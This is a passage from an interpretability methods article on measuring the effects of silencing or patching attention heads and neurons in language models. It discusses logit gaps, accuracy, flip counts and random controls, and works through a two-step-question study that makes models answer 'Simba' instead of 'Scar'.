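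Accuracy can stay stable even if the model gets different prompts right. If silencing the heads made the right name the most likely token on 53 prompts and stopped it from being the most likely on 50 others, accuracy over 500 prompts would also rise by 0.6 points. Opposite changes can cancel out in accuracy, just as they can in an average gap.

In Pythia, silencing the group of heads that attends to the repeated name together with the group that attends to the right name reversed the average gap, from 4.00 to −0.47. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%. The right name must still have been ahead on at least 37.6% of prompts, so the preference reversed on no more than 62.4%. A reader who saw only the negative average might think that nearly every answer had changed.

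As a control, Xu silenced the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers and repeated this with ten draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation for the random draws.

| Model | Selected heads attend to | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Right name | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| Pythia 1B | Repeated name | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
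| OLMo 1B | Right name | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| OLMo 1B | Repeated name | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Right name | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Repeated name | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

These controls measure accuracy but not the gap, and they don't include the combined intervention in Pythia, so we can't say how much of the fall from 3.95 to 0.95, or of the reversal to −0.47, is specific to the selected heads. In OLMoE, silencing random heads reduced accuracy more on average than silencing the heads that attend to the repeated name, so it may well have lowered the gap too. Ten draws are also too few for a strong test, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

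Xu may be right to conclude that one set of heads in OLMoE determines which token wins and another determines the margin. Silencing the heads that attend to the right name lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the accuracy results don't show which rival token gained. Those heads might mainly help the right name beat words like "the", while the other set helps it beat the repeated name. Measuring both gaps, Mary against John and Mary against the strongest other token, would distinguish these explanations.

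Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, as in a third intervention in OLMoE. Silencing heads that attend to the previous token raised accuracy by 26 points. The right name already scored higher than the repeated name on 99.6% of prompts, so a better choice between the names could account for at most 0.4 of those points. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from prompts where some other token had ranked first.

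Xu also found that the gap changed a lot while accuracy changed little on a different task. OLMo had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Silencing five heads selected for this task lowered the gap between suitable and unsuitable numbers by 1.98 but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Xu calls accuracy the wrong primary measure for such experiments and recommends reporting it with the gap and, ideally, a comparison of the full predictions.

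### A Sudoku neuron that changes the next move

The same questions arise for single neurons. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. Each of the 729 possible moves is a single token that names a cell and a digit. The paper identifies 91 neurons in the last MLP that each become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

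Silencing the neuron for one of two such cells lowers the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and barely affects the other cell. The researchers silenced the neuron for the cell that the model was about to fill, and the probability of that move fell by 0.59. The model had split most of its probability between these two moves, so it would now usually make the other one.

The model's choice changed, but both moves are correct, so a test that counted correct moves might have shown no effect even though the gap between the moves fell a lot.

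The neuron also has very little effect on which digit goes in the cell. Its output vector raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell almost equally, by 3.00 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10. These figures seem to be per unit of activation, since the researchers calculated them from the output vector alone. If so, an activation of about 3.8 would account for the measured fall of 11.4 logits, and silencing the neuron at that activation should change the gap between two digits in the same cell by only a few tenths of a logit.

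Earlier layers had already determined the digit, since the correct one had the highest logit of the nine in 98.77% of cases just before the last MLP. The neuron helps determine where the model plays next, so a researcher who compared 5 with 7 in the same cell would conclude that it hardly matters, while one who compared moves in different cells would find one of the largest effects of any neuron in the model.

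### A neuron for naming capitals

Arora and colleagues studied a neuron that can change the answer itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and looked for neurons that contributed strongly to its answers. One group, which they labelled "say a capital", included neuron 8079 in layer 23. They multiplied this neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question.

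Scaling this one neuron could change the model's most likely answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. For Dallas, the answer would change from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model works out the state first and that the neuron helps it get from the state to the capital.

A factor of 0 zeroes the neuron, a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger factors amplify it. The result therefore shows that the answer depends on the neuron's activation, but it does not measure the effect of silencing alone. Recording three possible answers was also important because, if the neuron promotes capitals in general, the gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento" might barely change even when "Texas" overtakes both.

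These results are probabilities for the next token, which may not determine the answer. A reply that starts with "Texas" could continue "Texas's capital is Austin". Researchers would have to let the model finish its reply to know whether silencing the neuron changed the answer.

### What to report together

No single measure covers all these cases, but running each prompt once clean and once with the neurons silenced gives everything in the following table except the generated text.

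| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Clean gap and effect on every prompt | Shows the size and direction of each change, including opposite changes that an average would hide |
| Number of flips in each direction | Shows how often the preference between the two answers reversed |
| Log-probability of each answer | Shows which answer moved and whether either is still likely |
| Most likely token before and after | Shows whether a third token took first place |
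| KL divergence | Detects changes among other tokens |
| Generated text | Shows the answer that the model actually gives |

Counting flips is necessary because a modest average fall in the gap can come with a clear loss of accuracy, as in the medical study. Studies should also report the same measures for random neurons, since a control that covers only accuracy can't show whether an effect on the gap is unusual.

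When checking the generated text, researchers should keep the neurons silenced at the token positions the experiment specifies until the model finishes its reply. They can then sort the replies into those that give the right answer, the competitor, another answer or no answer. The last two categories matter because the model may not give the competitor even when the gap reverses, as in two of the 28 reversals in the experiment with Scar and Simba.

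Generating replies by always taking the most likely token shows whether the model's default answer has changed. Sampling several replies per prompt, from both the clean and the silenced model, can also reveal a preference that has weakened but not reversed, as when the gap falls from 3.95 to 0.95.

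## A complete measurement: making a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar"

In the film *The Lion King*, Scar kills the father of Simba, the main character. Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, used this plot in a 2026 demonstration of how a few neurons can change a model's answer. The demonstration is part of Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models one by one.

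According to Yavuz, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of The Lion King. Goodfire picked out 18 neurons related to the film from an attribution graph, which maps the estimated influence of neurons on each other and on the answer. When those neurons were silenced, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were silenced instead, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91.

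These probabilities put a lower limit on the change in the gap. In the random run, "Simba" had a probability of at most 0.09, so the gap was at least log(0.91/0.09), or 2.3. If "Simba" was the most likely answer after the 18 neurons were removed, the gap was below zero, so removing them lowered it by at least 2.3 logits more than removing the random ones did.

The demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed, and the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose that number or what replaced the neurons' activations. Yavuz studied group size in three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with new questions and newly selected neurons. The results therefore can't confirm or refute Goodfire's, but they show how much careful measurement can add to such a demonstration.

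### The questions and the two answers

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each take two steps to answer. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must first identify the main character, Simba, and then recall that Scar killed his father. Simba is the bridge between the question and the answer, Scar. In a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the bridge is France and the answer is Paris.

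The gap is the logit of the answer's first token minus the logit of the bridge's first token. The bridge is a natural answer to compare against because the models often gave it by mistake. For example, they might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. All three models could answer nearly every step when it was asked as a separate question, but they could answer only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions.

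The experiment included a question for a given model if that model answered both single steps and the two-step question correctly, with a clean gap of at least 1. This left 11 questions for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma, or 32 of the 60 combinations of model and question. The results therefore describe how to disturb a model that has combined the two steps successfully, which these models did only about half the time.

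### Selecting and patching the neurons

Yavuz first asked the model the single-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and recorded the neurons' activations at the last token, where the model is about to write "Simba". If a neuron matters, copying its recorded activation into the same neuron while the model processes the two-step question should move the answer towards "Simba".

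Yavuz estimated this effect for every neuron from the gradient, then patched the 300 neurons with the largest estimates one at a time. As in the capital-city study, the group of 12 contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects could be included. Each question had its own group, which then stayed fixed. Yavuz again measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, or about 131,000 over the 32 cases.

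A neuron that is off during the riddle could still raise the logit of "Simba" when patching switches it on, even though removing it would do nothing. A successful patch therefore shows that these neurons can push the model to the bridge, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to solve the riddle. For comparison with removal, Yavuz also selected a separate group of 12 neurons for each question by the effect of zeroing.

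### Flips and written answers

Patching the full group reversed the preference in most cases, and patching random neurons from the same layers never did.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips, 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips, 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Median relative effect | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

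In the typical case, the patch moved the gap well past the tie.

The written answers show more variety than the count of flips. These are some of Qwen's:

| Subject of the question | Unmodified | Patched | Other group zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lion King | Scar | Simba | Simba |
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | France | France |
| Language spoken in Madrid's country | Spanish | Spain | Spanish |
| Birthplace of the Mona Lisa's painter | Italy | Leonardo da Vinci … | France |
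| First name of Apple's co-founder | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Jobs |
| Country of the Beatles' home city | England | Liverpool, England | Liverpool, England |

Of Qwen's 11 answers, 9 began with the bridge after patching and 6 after zeroing. "Liverpool, England" counts as beginning with the bridge, even though it then names the right country. On a question about the discoverer of relativity, patching changed the logit difference from favoring "Germany" to favoring "Einstein", but the model began with "Albert Einstein", so its first token was neither of them. On the Mona Lisa question, zeroing changed the answer to "France", which is neither the correct answer nor the bridge.

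### Which logit moved

Across the three models, patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Zeroing raised the bridge's logit by 2.7 and lowered the answer's by 5.4. Both interventions changed the gap by roughly 8 logits (medians don't add exactly), so they would look similar if we measured only the gap.

Yavuz concludes that patching pushes the model towards the bridge as well as away from the answer, while zeroing mainly weakens the answer. This is plausible for Qwen, where zeroing raised the bridge's logit by a median of only 0.5. The evidence is weaker for the three models together because raw logits have no fixed baseline. If zeroing also lowered every logit in the vocabulary by 1.35, then the bridge would have risen by about 4 relative to other tokens and the answer would have fallen by about 4, almost exactly as under patching. Subtracting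 the average logit before comparing would settle this.

### How much of the effect is disruption

The patch inserts activations from a prompt about Simba and also overwrites whatever the neurons were contributing to "Scar". To separate these effects, Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from a different two-step question, which contain nothing about the right bridge.

| Source of the activations | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
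|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the same question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| A different two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Unrelated activations produced about half the relative effect. They typically brought the model most of the way to a tie but not past it. The intervals are wide, from 0.02 to 1.40 in Qwen, so the share could differ a lot from one question to another. Still, much of the effect comes from disrupting the answer, so it would be too strong to claim that the group encodes the bridge.

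The result also differs from the capital-city study, where values from other questions had almost no effect. In the two-step study, the neurons' activations evidently vary with the question in ways that affect the answer. The group selected by zeroing behaved similarly. In Qwen, the median relative effect was 1.31 for zeroing this group and 1.37 for inserting values from another question.

A closer control would take the activations from the first step of another question, such as the one answered by "France", and insert them into the Lion King riddle. Both patches would then come from single-step questions and differ only in the bridge. If the "France" activations lowered the gap between "Scar" and "Simba" as much as the "Simba" activations did, the patch's effect would have little to do with Simba.

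### How few neurons are enough

With every subset measured, the smallest one that flips the answer can simply be looked up.

| Model | Smallest flipping subset for each question that flipped | Lion King |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 |

A single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 cases, and six or fewer were enough in 26. The Lion King question needed the most neurons in both Llama and Gemma, so the best-known example is not typical.

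These numbers are the sizes of the smallest subsets that flip the answer, so they reflect the most effective choice of neurons rather than a typical one. There are 495 ways to choose 4 neurons from 12, and on the Lion King question, the strongest subset of a given size did clearly more than the median subset of that size. The logit gap fell gradually as more neurons were patched, with no sudden jump. The number of neurons needed to bring it to zero therefore depends on the size of the clean gap and has no special meaning for how the neurons work together.

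With a noise floor of up to 0.5 logits, a subset that takes the gap just below zero could count as a flip only because of rounding. The counts are sensitive to such small differences. Late in the analysis, Yavuz stopped counting exact ties as flips, and three of the smallest subset sizes changed.

### Do the effects add up?

Here too, Yavuz compared the effect of silencing each subset with the sum of its neurons' separate effects, scaled by one slope per model. The scaled sum explained 90% of the variation in Qwen, 89% in Llama and 84% in Gemma, with slopes of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83. Silencing a typical subset therefore had an effect about a fifth smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Backups produce the opposite pattern under self-repair, where silencing components together has a larger effect than their separate effects suggest.

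Only 4 of 726 pairs of neurons in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma had a large interaction. But an interaction counted as large only if it exceeded three times the noise floor, a threshold that could be as high as 1.5 logits. If the separate effects of 12 neurons add up to 10 logits and their joint effect is 8, the missing 2 logits, spread evenly over the 66 pairs, come to about 0.03 per pair, which is far too little to detect. So the neurons can overlap noticeably as a group even though almost no pair appears to interact.

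### Two separate subsets that each flip the answer

Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Yavuz looked for such pairs among the minimal flipping subsets, which contain no smaller flipping subset. He found at least one pair for 3 of the 10 questions that flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. For these questions, no single neuron in the group is necessary for the flip.

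The clean gap made a large difference:

| Clean gap | Questions that flipped | With separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose silencing any one of 12 neurons lowers the gap by 0.6, and these effects add. If the clean gap is 3.2, silencing any six neurons flips the answer, and so does silencing the other six. If the clean gap is 4, it takes seven, and any two sets of seven share at least two neurons. Only the clean gap differs between the two cases, so the pattern is not evidence that a model stores its answer more redundantly when it is unsure.

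If the effects simply add up, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group has a relative effect above 2. The medians of 1.89 and 1.82 mean that at most five questions in Llama and five in Gemma can have exceeded 2, yet seven in each had separate flipping subsets. Overlap between the neurons' effects probably explains the remaining cases, because each half of a group then has a larger effect by itself than its share of the joint effect.

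The cut-off of 4 is exploratory because Yavuz chose it after seeing the results for Qwen. A cut-off chosen to fit one set of data will usually separate those data better than new data. Qwen also had both the largest clean gaps and the fewest separate subsets on the questions shared by all three models, so some other property of Qwen could explain why it had so few subsets. Testing the cut-off on Llama and Gemma alone would be fairer, and testing it on new questions would be better still.

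Yavuz also did not check the separate subsets by letting the model write its answer. The four small subsets checked this way, all from Qwen's Lion King question, each produced "Simba", but all four had two neurons in common.

### Other wordings and other questions

If a group of neurons selected on one wording has to do with the question's content, it should still work on another wording. Yavuz tested every group on rewordings of the same question and compared the ranking of their effects with the ranking on the original wording. The median rank correlation was 0.98 for Qwen and Llama and 0.97 for Gemma.

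These correlations would be fairly high even if the neurons' effects on different wordings were unrelated, because larger subsets tend to have larger effects on any prompt. If the 12 neurons' effects on two wordings were unrelated, but all positive and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation over subsets would still be about 0.75. The observed values are well above that, so the individual neurons keep much the same relative strengths across wordings. A rank correlation can't show whether the effects were also similar in size across wordings.

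The groups had little effect on other questions. Yavuz tested each group on a different two-step question, patching it with activations from that question's own first step. The median relative effect was 0.18 in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 on the question the group was selected for. A constant signal like the one in the capital-city study would have transferred much better.

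These medians combine different kinds of question pairs. Several of the 20 questions ask for the capital of a country, and Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer from a capital to a state on most of their 50 questions by rescaling one neuron. A group of neurons selected on the Eiffel Tower question might therefore transfer well to the Pyramids question but hardly at all to the Lion King question. Grouping the results by the kind of second step would show whether the neurons are specific to one question or to one kind of step.

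### From a billion parameters to 32 billion

For the questions tested, there is good evidence that silencing the selected neurons can change the model's answer to the bridge, that silencing a few of them is often enough, and that the effect persists under rewording. The controls were limited to one random group of neurons per question. None of the 32 random groups caused a flip, but the true flip rate for such groups could still be as high as about 9%. A harder test would use control neurons whose activations change as much between the two prompts as those of the selected neurons.

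Patching only at the last token also leaves out neurons that compute the bridge earlier in the prompt. The selection could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. "Smallest" and "separate" refer to subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, and the rest of the model may contain other groups with the same effect.

Larger models may need more neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Goodfire's essay, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons per token had to be kept in each. The count grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts are for prediction in general, not for a choice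 between two names, but they are a reason not to expect four neurons to be enough in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Getting a model to answer with the bridge may also be unusually easy. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But in the two-step questions, the wrong answer is already part of the solution, the models often give it on their own, and the patch supplies activations from a prompt where it is correct. Making the model answer "Mufasa" might require changing many more neurons.

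### A reporting checklist

Yavuz recommends that studies of neuron groups report the clean gap, a control with activations from other inputs, and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. With the other difficulties in this case, the list becomes:

- the two answers, the tokens that represent them, and the rule for keeping prompts
- the clean gap and the effect for every prompt
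- how many neurons were candidates, and which prompts served to select them
- the replacement values, their source prompt and the token positions
- the change in each answer's logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary, with the written answers
- results for many random groups, including neurons whose activations change by a similar amount
- results for the same neurons with activations from other questions
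- the median effect of subsets of each size, as well as the smallest subset that flips the answer
- the noise floor, and the number of flips that exceed it
- the size of the effect on rewordings and on other questions
- every threshold chosen after seeing the data
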